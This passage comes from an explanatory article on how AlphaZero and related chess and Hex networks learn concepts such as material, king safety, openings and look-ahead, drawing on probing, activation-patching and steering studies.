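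The preprint and the journal version differ on when these concepts start to matter. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues say that material matters from about 16k training steps, while king safety, mobility and threats matter from about 32k, and space matters only late and weakly. The journal version adds a statistical test of when each weight first differs from zero, which puts some of the dates much earlier.

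| Concept | First weight distinguishable from zero | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 2k steps | Grows mainly between 10k and 30k, levels off, then declines |
| Space | 2k steps | Contributes little, and late |
| King safety, mobility, threats | After 8k steps | Grow substantially only from 32k |
| Imbalance | 32k steps | Stays tiny and soon returns to about zero |

The two accounts are compatible because a weight can differ reliably from zero and still be too small to matter. Space, the clearest case, is one of the first two concepts to pass the test but never becomes important. The size of a weight is a better guide to what shapes AlphaZero's judgement than when it becomes detectable, so the preprint's order is more useful here.

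In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, the chess journalist Peter Doggers writes that the importance of material plateaus and then falls, while subtler concepts such as mobility and king safety become more important. Similarly, beginners learn to count pieces first and later learn when to give some up for an attack.

Part of the early growth in the weights could come from the network's values spreading out. An untrained network's values have no reliable connection with any of the six concepts. As training makes the network more decisive, its values move towards −1 and 1, and the weights have to grow to match. The researchers removed this effect for the piece values by dividing by the pawn's weight, but the six concepts have no such common unit. The effect can't explain why the weight for material falls while others rise, or why the weight for imbalance stays near zero throughout.

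The regression also complicates one conclusion from the probes, that material, threats and imbalance don't feed directly into the value because they fade from the later layers. The regression supports this for imbalance, which gets almost no weight, but material gets a large weight and threats gain weight too. Most likely, the later layers merge material with other considerations into a general estimate of who is winning. Material would then be hard for a probe to isolate, even though it had a large effect on the value. Fading from the later layers is therefore poor evidence that a concept has little influence on the value.

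### Concepts that share weight

The main weakness of the regression is that its six concepts overlap. A side with an extra rook also tends to have more mobility and make more threats. If two concepts always rose and fell together, weights of 0.6 and 0 would predict the value exactly as well as 0.3 and 0.3, and there would be no way to tell which pair was right. Stockfish's terms don't overlap that completely, so the weights are still informative, but part of the apparent shift from material to mobility may be a change in how the regression divides weight between the two.

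Concepts missing from the list cause a similar problem. Stockfish's term for passed pawns is not among the six. If AlphaZero learns to value a far-advanced pawn, the regression attributes that value to listed concepts that tend to occur alongside one, perhaps threats or space.

Press and Golubev (2026) deal with overlap directly in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They had language models propose simple yes-or-no descriptions of positions, called motifs, and tested each on 200,000 positions from strong players' online games. The player to move was clearly better in half of these positions and clearly worse in the other half. The motif "ahead in material" held in 61.5% of the better positions and 5.5% of the worse ones. When more than 70% of the better positions that fitted a new motif also fitted an existing one, they kept only the motif that separated better from worse positions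 more sharply. Two motifs in a list are therefore less likely to be the same idea under different names.

Their figures concern a modern version of Stockfish, not AlphaZero, but they help to explain why material comes first. Material is easy to compute and is a strong indicator of who stands better, so a network just beginning to predict results gains more from it than from almost anything else. But in 38.5% of the better positions the player was not ahead in material, and a network that only counted pieces would misjudge many of these.

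Even if the concepts were perfectly separate, the formula would only summarise AlphaZero's judgement. It gives king safety the same weight in every position, although an exposed king is a much bigger problem when the opponent has pieces nearby to attack it. The network can learn such combinations, but a weighted sum can only average over them. If the network became better at judging which attacks work late in its training, the weight on king safety might hardly change.

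The regression also covers only the value, not the prior used to propose moves. Sandmann and colleagues later studied the prior in Leela Chess Zero's network. They measured how much the moves each layer favours would be expected to change Stockfish 8's concept scores.

### Kramnik's assessment of the games

McGrath and colleagues compared the regression's results with the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the study. They matched versions of AlphaZero saved during one training run against each other, with 100 games per pairing: 16k training steps against 32k, 32k against 64k, and 64k against 128k. Kramnik studied games from these matches and described how the versions differed before seeing the study's other results.

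The 32k version won all 100 games against the 16k version. Kramnik found that the 16k version had only "a crude understanding of material value". In complicated positions it misjudged what the pieces were worth, made bad exchanges and lost because it had too little material left. The 32k version had a solid grasp of material and exploited these mistakes.

Against the 32k version, the 64k version won 79 games, drew 20 and lost one. Kramnik thought the 64k version was somewhat stronger in every respect, but that the main difference was in king safety when the two sides had different kinds of pieces. The 32k version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, in which a player gives up material for an advantage that takes many moves to appear. It also overestimated its own attacks and ended up in lost positions.

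The versions in the last pairing also differed in king safety, though more subtly. The 128k version was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted material that the 64k version sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less difference between the two versions in positional play and in the endgame, when few pieces remain.

The first two comparisons match the regression closely. The weight on material grows mainly between 10k and 30k training steps, and the weight on king safety grows substantially from 32k. The third comparison shows something the regression could not, because none of the regression's six concepts measures whether a particular attack will work.

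Kramnik had not seen the numbers, so he couldn't have fitted his descriptions to them. But the agreement may reflect what he already expected, since any strong player would expect a learner to master material before the finer points of attack and defence. The study had no second assessor without a stake in it. The games were also fast, which makes oversights more common. Crude mistakes hide subtle ones, because a version that keeps losing pieces loses its games before its positional weaknesses can matter. Kramnik's order is certainly the order in which faults stopped deciding games, but the network may have been learning about king safety well before this showed in its play.

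### Whether tactics come before positional play

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero acquired tactical skill before positional skill. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues tested this with ten openings that lead to tactical play and ten that lead to positional play. According to Doggers, the tactical set included the Najdorf and the King's Indian, and the positional set included the Berlin and the Queen's Gambit Declined. Successive versions of AlphaZero played 1,000 games from each set, and the researchers converted the scores into Elo gains.

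The conversion reverses the formula for expected scores. If a player's average score is s, the estimated lead is

d = 400 · log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

In the match that Kramnik saw between the 32k and 64k versions, the later version won 79 of 100 games and drew 20, so s = 0.79 + 0.10 = 0.89. Its lead is therefore 400 · log₁₀(0.89/0.11), or about 363 points. In the larger test, the later version scored 0.891 from the tactical openings, which gives a lead of 365 points, and 0.877 from the positional openings. The preprint converts the second score to 343 points, but the formula gives 341.

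For the next stage of training, from 64k to 128k steps, the estimated gains were 152 points in tactical openings and 123 in positional ones. The journal version of the paper contains an error in its results for a 100-game match. It gives the network at 128k steps 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, which add up to only 80 games. If the missing 20 games were draws, the score was 0.72 and the lead about 164 points, reasonably close to the estimates from the larger test. Leaving those games out gives a lead of 215 points, which is much further from those estimates.

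AlphaZero therefore improved more in tactical openings at both stages, which fits Kramnik's impression. McGrath and colleagues call this only circumstantial evidence and say that the order in which skills develop needs further work. They are right to be cautious. The first difference is only 22 points. If draws were about as common as in the games Kramnik saw, its standard error would be about 17 points even with 1,000 games behind each figure, so chance could easily have produced it. The second difference, 29 points, has a standard error of about 12 and is less likely to be due to chance. But neither standard error accounts for the choice of openings, and with only ten in each set, a few unusual ones could shift the result.

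An opening is also an imperfect test of any one skill. A player can lose a game from a quiet opening through a tactical oversight, and a sharp opening can lead to a long endgame. Some positional openings are also hard for either side to win. Tomašev and colleagues say a main line of the Berlin leads to drawish positions. More draws pull both players' scores towards one half and shrink the estimated rating gap, even if the stronger player has improved as much in positional play as in tactics.

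The pattern of gains doesn't show whether AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play either. If it did, the positional gains should at some point overtake the tactical ones. They hadn't by 128,000 steps, but the test stops there, with more than 850,000 steps of training left.

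## AlphaZero's openings compared with five centuries of human play

McGrath and colleagues compared the openings recorded in chess archives from each period with those AlphaZero's network favoured at successive training checkpoints, to see whether its training retraced the history of human chess. Openings suit this purpose because a player's choice depends partly on ideas about material, space, mobility and king safety.

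The human games came from ChessBase, and the oldest dates from 1475. The researchers used all 135 games available from before 1800, 1,175 from 1800 to 1850, and 9,615 from 1850 to 1900. From the twentieth century on, they used about 10,000 games per decade. Up to 1970 they picked these at random from games of at least 20 moves, and after that they took the games of the highest-rated players. For AlphaZero, they used the prior at successive checkpoints of three training runs, each started from different random parameters.

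### The spread of first moves

White can begin a game in 20 ways, with 16 pawn moves and 4 knight moves. To measure how widely players spread their choices, the researchers used entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of games that begin with move i, or the prior's probability for that move. If everyone plays the same move, H is 0. If all 20 moves are equally common, H is log₂ 20, or 4.32. As an example, suppose 95% of games begin with 1.e4 and 5% with 1.d4. Then

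H = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 ≈ 0.29 bits

where 0.074 and 4.32 are the values of −log₂ pᵢ for the two moves. Raising 2 to the power H gives the number of equally common moves that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.2 in this example.

| Who chose the first move | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of equally common moves |
|---|---|---|
| People, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top players, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
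| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 | 6.8, 7.0 and 8.1 |

People at first opened with 1.e4 almost every time and gradually added other moves. By the early twentieth century 1.d4 was slightly more popular, and 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 gained ground later. AlphaZero at first played every opening move and gradually dropped most of them.

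The opposite directions are less surprising given where each side started. An untrained network spreads its prior almost evenly across moves, so AlphaZero began near maximum entropy and could do little but narrow its choices. The oldest human games have an entropy close to zero, so human play could do little but widen. McGrath and colleagues say the reason for the difference is unclear, but suggest that it could reflect a fundamental difference between people and neural networks, or a difference in the data. The archive mostly holds the games of fairly expert players and pools the knowledge of many people, while AlphaZero's data include its games as a beginner and follow a single changing strategy. The difference in data seems enough to explain the early part of the comparison, because no archive holds the first games of people who had only just learned the rules.

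AlphaZero's prior also remains broader than human practice at the end of training. This is partly because noise and random early moves in its self-play games keep giving even poor first moves some visits, so the network keeps some probability on every move.

A small amount of this could produce the whole gap. Suppose a network gave 85% of its probability to 1.e4, 1.d4, 1.Nf3 and 1.c4, divided among them with the modern human entropy of 1.87 bits, and spread the other 15% evenly over the remaining 16 moves. Its entropy would be 2.80 bits, within AlphaZero's range. The broader prior is therefore weak evidence that AlphaZero rates more first moves as good than people do. The researchers give a similar warning about the prior's swing towards 1.d4 late in training, because the self-play games behind it are quick and partly random.

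### A burst of opening knowledge

AlphaZero's prior over opening moves stayed roughly uniform for the first 25,000 training steps. Most of the familiar opening moves then rose to prominence between steps 25,000 and 60,000, a span of 3.5% of the training.

McGrath and colleagues describe three examples. In the first, the network adopted 1.e4 and 1.d4 as White's opening moves within about 30,000 training steps, and the change for 1.e4 took only about 10,000. In the second, the probabilities of 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 after 1.e4 e5 both rose quickly, but the network dropped 2.d4 almost as fast and settled on 2.Nf3, the usual human choice. The third concerns the four classical replies to 1.e4, which are 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6. They began with 20% of the prior probability, as four of 20 equally likely moves would. By the end of the window they held 80%, an average of 20% each, while the other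 16 replies averaged just over 1%.

The burst came after the network had learned most of what it would learn about material. McGrath and colleagues explain this order in their preprint. When both sides give away pieces at random, the first move has almost no effect on the result. Once the network values pieces well enough to keep them, a better opening starts to win more games, and the network learns from those games to prefer it.

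The researchers also considered whether the long wait before the burst could be an artefact. The random games that training starts with can't explain it. They fill a store of a million positions, but the network processes 4,096 positions per step, so it gets through a million in fewer than 250 steps. By step 25,000, training had also replaced the network that generates the games 25 times. The length of the wait does depend on the settings, and the researchers say it would change if training replaced that network more or less often. They studied only the settings that had produced the strongest program.

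Silver and colleagues had already tracked how often AlphaZero's self-play included the 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database. AlphaZero discovered all 12 without help and played them frequently during training. It also beat Stockfish convincingly in 100-game matches starting from each opening, so its skill was not limited to a few openings. But because the list included only openings popular with people, it would miss any that AlphaZero favoured and people neglected.

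### The Ruy Lopez in four training runs

The networks from different training runs agree on many basic opening moves, but McGrath and colleagues found many positions in which the preferred move changed from run to run. They describe one in detail, from the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, which begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that protects Black's pawn on e5. Black can attack the bishop with 3...a6 or attack White's pawn on e4 with 3...Nf6, known as the Berlin defence. Many strong players now consider these two moves equally good. The researchers added a fourth training run for this position, and the table gives each network's prior after a million steps.

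| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | These two together | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 94.7% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 93.5% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 93.5% | 1.3% |

Two networks strongly favour the Berlin and two strongly favour 3...a6, but the combined share of the two moves is nearly the same in every run, at about 94%. All four networks therefore settled on the same two replies and differed only in which they put first. Averaged over the runs, the Berlin gets 48.7% and 3...a6 gets 45.4%, so the four networks together resemble a population of players who each specialise in one defence.

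McGrath and colleagues reasonably take the split as support for the human view that neither move is clearly better. Training can produce a prior of 90% for one move even when the alternative is almost as good. If the search rates one move slightly higher early on, that move gets more visits, the network raises its prior, and the next search favours it more from the start. When the alternative is just as good, the results of later games do little to correct this preference, so chance in the early games could decide which move the network ends up favouring. The researchers did not test this mechanism, and four runs are too few to estimate how often each outcome would occur.

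### How people came round to the Berlin

The Berlin's history in human play is much longer. Players in the city of Berlin analysed it in the nineteenth century, and it appeared in the first official world championship match in 1886. Emanuel Lasker, world champion from 1894 to 1921, played it often. It then fell out of favour because players thought it passive. Garry Kasparov, champion from 1985 to 2000, recalls in *Kasparov on Berlin Defense* that after Lasker's 1908 title match, 73 years passed before Viktor Korchnoi tried it against Anatoly Karpov in 1981 and lost.

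Korchnoi had used an older version, in which Black develops a bishop on the fifth move. The modern version continues 4.O-O Nxe4 5.d4 Nd6 6.Bxc6 dxc6 7.dxe5 Nf5 8.Qxd8+ Kxd8. The queens are traded, Black can no longer castle, and Black has two pawns on the same file. In return, Black keeps both bishops, and White has trouble making progress without opening lines for them. According to Kasparov, this version's reputation was hardly better than the old one's in 2000, when Vladimir Kramnik used it against him in four games of their title match, all of them drawn. ChessBase's *25 Years Ago* recounts that Kasparov got into difficulties in the second of these games and needed some luck to escape. He later wrote, admitting to a slight exaggeration, that "the Berlin cost me my World Championship title". Other leading players soon took it up.

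In their preprint, McGrath and colleagues contrast the Berlin's slow rehabilitation among human players with AlphaZero, which they say came to prefer it quite rapidly once it had mastered the basics. The run they illustrate adopted the Berlin after about 100,000 steps, but two of the four runs ended up with 3...a6, the move most people preferred before 2000. The chess columnist Raymond Keene's statement that the Berlin "has also found favour with the AlphaZero software program" needs the same qualification. If the researchers had trained only run 1, they might have reported that AlphaZero confirmed the traditional human choice. The journal version puts more weight on the disagreement between runs, as evidence that even copies of the same program can reach mastery by different paths.

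### Fashion and an uneven record

Human openings also change for reasons unrelated to the strength of the moves. Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023), in *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, treat openings as a cultural practice that players pass on to one another. They describe the Romantic style of the eighteenth century, in which players wanted to win with flair. Refusing a gambit, an offer of material for an attack, could seem ungentlemanly, and players rarely opened with the queen's pawn. In the 1927 world championship match, almost every game began with the Queen's Gambit Declined, which starts with 1.d4. Some of the early preference for 1.e4 was therefore probably a matter of taste, and the rise in entropy should not all be attributed to growing knowledge.

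Lappo and colleagues measured such influences in modern play using 3.4 million games from 1971 to 2019 by players rated 2000 or above. In their simplest model, players copy the previous year's moves in proportion to how common they were. They then looked for departures from this pattern in three positions, fitting the model to games from 1980 onwards.

One departure from simple copying was a preference for rarer moves. After 1.d4, players chose 1...d5 more often than copying predicts when it was uncommon, and less often when it was common, by up to 1.9 percentage points. They treated 1...Nf6 similarly. In the Caro-Kann (1.e4 c6), one capture became less popular as its results worsened, which suggests that players paid attention to how often it won. In the Najdorf, a line of the Sicilian, the pawn move 6.h3 spread as its results improved among the year's top 50 players. Lappo and colleagues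 interpret this as imitation of the elite, though success in elite games could also be a sign that a move is good.

The first of these influences may explain part of the contrast in the Ruy Lopez. A rare move is more valuable to a human player because the opponent has probably not prepared for it. If everyone defends with 3...a6, the Berlin becomes more attractive, which helps keep both moves in use. AlphaZero can't gain anything by surprise in self-play because its opponent has the same knowledge. It also has no champion to copy. Kramnik's success in 2000 changed what thousands of people played, whereas one AlphaZero run has no effect on another.

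Too few early human games survive to support precise figures. If the 135 games from before 1800 contained only 1.e4 and one other first move, an entropy of 0.33 bits would mean that about eight games began with the other move. Eight more such games would have raised the figure above 0.5. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) notes that before the 1950s people recorded only interesting games, so the surviving games are also a biased sample. The sample then switches in 1970 from random games to those of top players, which could have shifted the entropy even if people played the same way. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the games differs between periods, but count professional play and computer analysis as part of human progress.

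At some point, first moves also stop being informative about human learning. *Large-scale Analysis* finds that their shares fluctuated between 1900 and 1960 and then tended to stabilise, and Lappo and colleagues find them mostly constant from 1971 to 2019. People kept learning in those decades, but the changes came later in the game. In the Najdorf, for example, 6.f4 nearly disappeared while 6.h3 became popular. McGrath and colleagues call their comparison narrow because it leaves out the middlegame and the endgame, where positions seldom repeat and people's preferences are much harder to estimate.

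### Whether chess dictates an order of discovery

Nenad Tomašev, a co-author of the study, told Doggers that he wanted to know whether chess theory would develop the same way if history started again. He compared AlphaZero, which researchers can retrain many times, to a "Petri dish" for studying this question. He said the training runs agree to some extent, but by no means completely.

The comparison can only cover the order of discoveries, because training steps do not correspond to years. Each step uses the same number of positions, while the number of games people played and recorded per year has grown enormously. A beginner can learn 1.e4 from a book in a minute, without understanding why it is good, but AlphaZero needed about 25,000 steps to begin favouring ordinary opening moves. Training takes at most about 30 positions from each game on average, so those steps required more than three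 million self-play games, about as many as Lappo and colleagues collected from half a century of serious human play.

The order in which AlphaZero learned probably comes partly from chess itself. Any player that learns only from results will have trouble telling a good opening from a bad one until it can hold on to its pieces, so some grasp of material has to come first. The rules also seem to limit where training can end up, since all four networks settled on the same two replies to the Ruy Lopez. But the rules don't determine which of two equally good moves a player learns to prefer, and human players could easily have come to favour the Berlin a century earlier.

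Other parts of the order may come from the way AlphaZero searches. For example, Kramnik's impression was that it learned tactics before positional play. McGrath and colleagues suggest that positional play requires looking further ahead, which the program can't do while its prior is spread over many moves. If the prior were spread evenly over 20 moves in every position, looking two plies ahead would take 20 + 400 = 420 positions, and a third ply would add another 8,000. The 800 simulations AlphaZero gets per move in self-play would run out near the start of that third ply. With only seven promising moves in each position, it could look three plies ahead by examining 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 positions. Real searches are less even, but a narrower prior does let them go deeper. A person learning from a good teacher would not face this limit, and might learn positional ideas earlier.

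All the runs used the same network design, search and training settings, so an order that appears in every run could come from chess itself or from AlphaZero's method. Retraining the same program can't separate the two causes, but testing networks with other designs, or networks trained on other games, could.

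## The same questions asked of other game-playing networks

Researchers have asked similar questions about networks that differ from AlphaZero's in design, training data and, in one case, the game they play. Some of these networks are public, so researchers could also change a network's activations and see whether its moves change, a step that McGrath and colleagues left to others.

| Network | Game | What it learned from |
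|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style Hex agents | Hex | Games against themselves |
| Leela Chess Zero's transformer | Chess | Self-play searches by an earlier Leela network |
| Stockfish 14.1's evaluation network | Chess | Positions generated by engines |
| A transformer with 270 million parameters | Chess | Stockfish's evaluations |

### Hex: encoding a concept and acting on it

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges. One basic idea is the bridge, a pair of one player's stones that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

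In *Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) used probes to find out whether the networks of AlphaZero-type Hex agents encode a concept, and behavioural tests to find out whether the agents act on it. A behavioural test presents a position in which the concept determines the right move. In the test for the bridge concept, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two cells, and the agent passes if it fills the other. Behavioural tests cover the whole agent, including its search, and don't need access to activations.

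The two tests give different results during training because the search discovers concepts before the network learns to encode them. This is expected from AlphaZero's training method, since trying the moves in a search can show that a broken bridge loses. A program can therefore play according to a concept that its network doesn't yet encode. With its search, AlphaZero may likewise have acted on some concepts well before probes could detect them in its network.

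Lovering and colleagues also found that the final layers best encode concepts for short-term planning at the end of the game, and the middle layers those for long-term planning. Similarly, in AlphaZero's chess network, probes for mate threats kept improving up to the last layer, while scores for many other concepts levelled off halfway through the network.

Behavioural tests also have a weakness. Lovering and colleagues show that the agents often waste moves. An agent trained only to win gains nothing by winning sooner, so it can ignore a broken bridge if it will win anyway. Failing a behavioural test is therefore good evidence of a missing concept only if the wrong move loses the game.

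### The squares of future moves in Leela's network

Newer networks from Leela Chess Zero are transformers, the design behind today's language models. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies one with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096), and the weight sets how much information one square takes in from the other.

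Since the activations belong to squares, the researchers could test whether the network, run without search, uses information about moves that it would play later. In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each side's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network looks ahead, the activations on h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

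They tested this with activation patching:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Change one detail of the board, for instance by adding or removing a piece, so that a different move becomes best.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
4. Run it on the original board again, but at one layer and one square, replace the activations with the saved ones.
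5. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the probability of the correct move has fallen.

If the probability falls sharply, the replaced activations held information that the network needed. The choice of change in step 2 matters because a large change would disturb everything at once. The researchers generated many small changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a smaller, weaker network. They chose the puzzles similarly, starting with 900,000 from the chess site Lichess and removing those that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500.

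They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's landing square. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce the probability from 50% to 37%.

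The researchers also found a path by which this information reaches the first move. One of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights, in head 12 of layer 12, controls how much information the first move's landing square receives from the third move's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

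Another 78 heads connect squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles used for this test. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses the heads for the relevant piece to compute what that piece would do after it landed. A simple probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random parameters.

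This is better evidence of look-ahead than AlphaZero's mate-threat probes provide, because changing the information changes the network's move. It doesn't show how often the network looks ahead. The puzzles are unusually hard, with a single best line, and the selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures the piece, compared with 47% before selection. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues claim only that look-ahead plays an important part in many complex tactical positions.

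### Longer lines and competing lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The effect of the fifth move's landing square depends on the pattern of moves before it. The effect is strong when the opponent has twice captured the piece that just moved, and almost absent when the player's fifth move lands where the opponent has just moved. The relation is much the same for the third and seventh moves, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. Probes predicted the seventh move's landing square poorly, though better than they did from a random network, so the network's look-ahead seems to reach its limit at about seven moves.

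Cruz also tested whether the network compares different lines, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Replacing activations on the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to compare the two lines.

The opponent's replies are a puzzling exception. In both studies, replacing activations on the squares of those replies had little effect when the player's own moves were on different squares, even though Cruz's probes could read the replies. As possible explanations, Jenner and colleagues suggest that removing the opponent's best reply from the calculation wouldn't make the player's first move look worse, and that most replies in these puzzles are obvious.

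Cruz concedes that the experiments can't separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A mechanism that responds to certain patterns of captures at any distance has elements of both. Either way, the network uses information about moves that haven't been played yet, whereas the AlphaZero probes could not show that the network used the information they read from it.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a Leela network's computation by replacing both its attention and its other modules with approximations in which only a few features are active at a time. This let them trace the tactical considerations behind a move in a detailed case study. They report that the network reasons about several things in parallel, which agrees with Cruz's finding on competing lines. They connect this parallel reasoning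 with the design of the network's policy head. In the network that Jenner and colleagues studied, the policy head scores each move from the activations on the move's starting and landing squares, so the network has to prepare the scores for all moves in parallel.

### Solutions that the last layers override

A network may find a move by looking ahead and still not play it. Sandmann and colleagues took the same Leela network and fed the activations from each layer straight to the policy head, skipping the later layers. This gave move probabilities for each layer, and they then had the layers play games against one another.

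| Moves chosen after | Elo in the tournament |
|---|---|
| The input | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| The full network | 2268 |

More than half of the rise comes after layer 10. This fits McGrath and colleagues' suggestion that AlphaZero's later layers are busy selecting moves.

The last layers also make the network's move worse in some positions. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles that an intermediate layer solved and the full network didn't. In 68.3% of these, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and got similar results. The third move's square still had an outsized effect on the probability of the correct move, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.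 In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe moves. To measure it, they computed how much a set of move probabilities would be expected to improve one of Stockfish 8's scores:

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s))

Here π(m) is the probability of move m, c(s) is the concept's score in the current position, and c(s′) is its score after the move. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers put more weight on the safety of the player's own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

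The researchers then found the change in activations that would alter Δc most for the full network, averaged this direction over ordinary positions, and added it to the activations while the network solved puzzles. Weakening the network's preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats gave the best result. At layer 13, this raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. It also recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 overridden solutions, which the researchers had not used to choose the settings. Adding random directions had much less effect.

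This is the clearest case in which changing a direction defined by a human-coded concept changed a chess network's moves for a predicted reason. But the researchers derived the direction from its effect on the final move probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show that the network computes anything like Stockfish's threat score before it reaches them. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than bring out solutions the network had already found. It seems to make the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices.

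When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original self-play search on the overridden puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target isn't at fault. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network relied on a preference that works well in ordinary games. The search is ahead of the network here, as it was for the Hex agents, and the complete program finds these moves if given enough search.

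### Stockfish's own neural network

Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network to evaluate positions. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson examined version 14.1. That version still contained the hand-written evaluation, so they could compare it with the network on the same 100,000 positions.

The researchers fitted a weighted sum of the hand-written evaluation's thirteen concept scores to the network's output. They measured each concept's contribution by its Shapley value, which is the average increase in r² from adding that concept, across all possible orders of adding the thirteen. The table gives the largest contributions and those of threats and space.

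| Concept | Contribution to the network's evaluation | Contribution to the hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

"Winnable" lowers the score in endgames known to be hard to win, such as those where each side has one bishop and the two move on opposite colours. Material contributes the most and space very little, as in AlphaZero's value.

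The overall fit is less certain. The study reports that the thirteen concepts explain less than 50% of the variation in the network's evaluations. But Shapley values should add up to the r² of the full fit. Those for the hand-written evaluation add up to 1.00, as they must, but those for the network add up to 0.75, so the two figures for the network can't both describe the same fit. With either figure, a weighted sum of Stockfish's old concepts leaves a good part of the variation in the network's evaluations unexplained.

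King safety contributes less than a quarter as much to the network's evaluation as to the hand-written one, and probes also read it poorly. These results don't show that the network neglects the king, because its version of king safety is better than the hand-written function's. In positions where the two evaluations clearly favoured opposite sides, the researchers found that the hand-written function often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. The network judged such attacks more realistically.

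The inspection also showed that Stockfish's network can detect forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. McGrath and colleagues had linked AlphaZero's similar ability to its training to predict the search's moves. Stockfish's network doesn't propose moves, so learning to predict them can't be necessary for this ability. Learning to predict how positions turn out seems to be enough, since a position with an unanswered fork usually turns out badly.

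The researchers probed the network's input and its first hidden layer for concepts. Every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer than from the input. The score for "winnable", the second most important concept, more than quadrupled, while the score for space hardly changed. In these two cases, the gain roughly matched the concept's importance.

The later retraining experiment by Pálsson and Björnsson makes that match look less reliable, because the two also probed networks they had trained without examples of a given concept. For the less important concepts, such as a pair of knights against none, probes did about as well on these networks as on the normal one. A probe can presumably derive such a concept from general information about which pieces are on the board. For an advantage in queens or a pair of bishops, accuracy fell noticeably.

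This drop in accuracy indicated a concept's importance better than accuracy itself did. Across the same six concepts, its correlation with the loss of playing strength was 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for small neural networks used as probes, compared with 0.69 for the accuracy of linear probes on the normal network. The method requires retraining the network for each concept, which would take a lot of computation for a network of AlphaZero's size.

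### Concepts that fade in a chess transformer

Material, imbalance and threats are easier to read from the early layers of AlphaZero's network than from its late ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a much broader decline in another network and conclude that its deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

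Their network is a transformer with 270 million parameters and 18 layers, which plays at grandmaster level without search. Its makers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations, so any human ideas in it could have come from Stockfish. Studying it therefore can't show whether such ideas arise from self-play.

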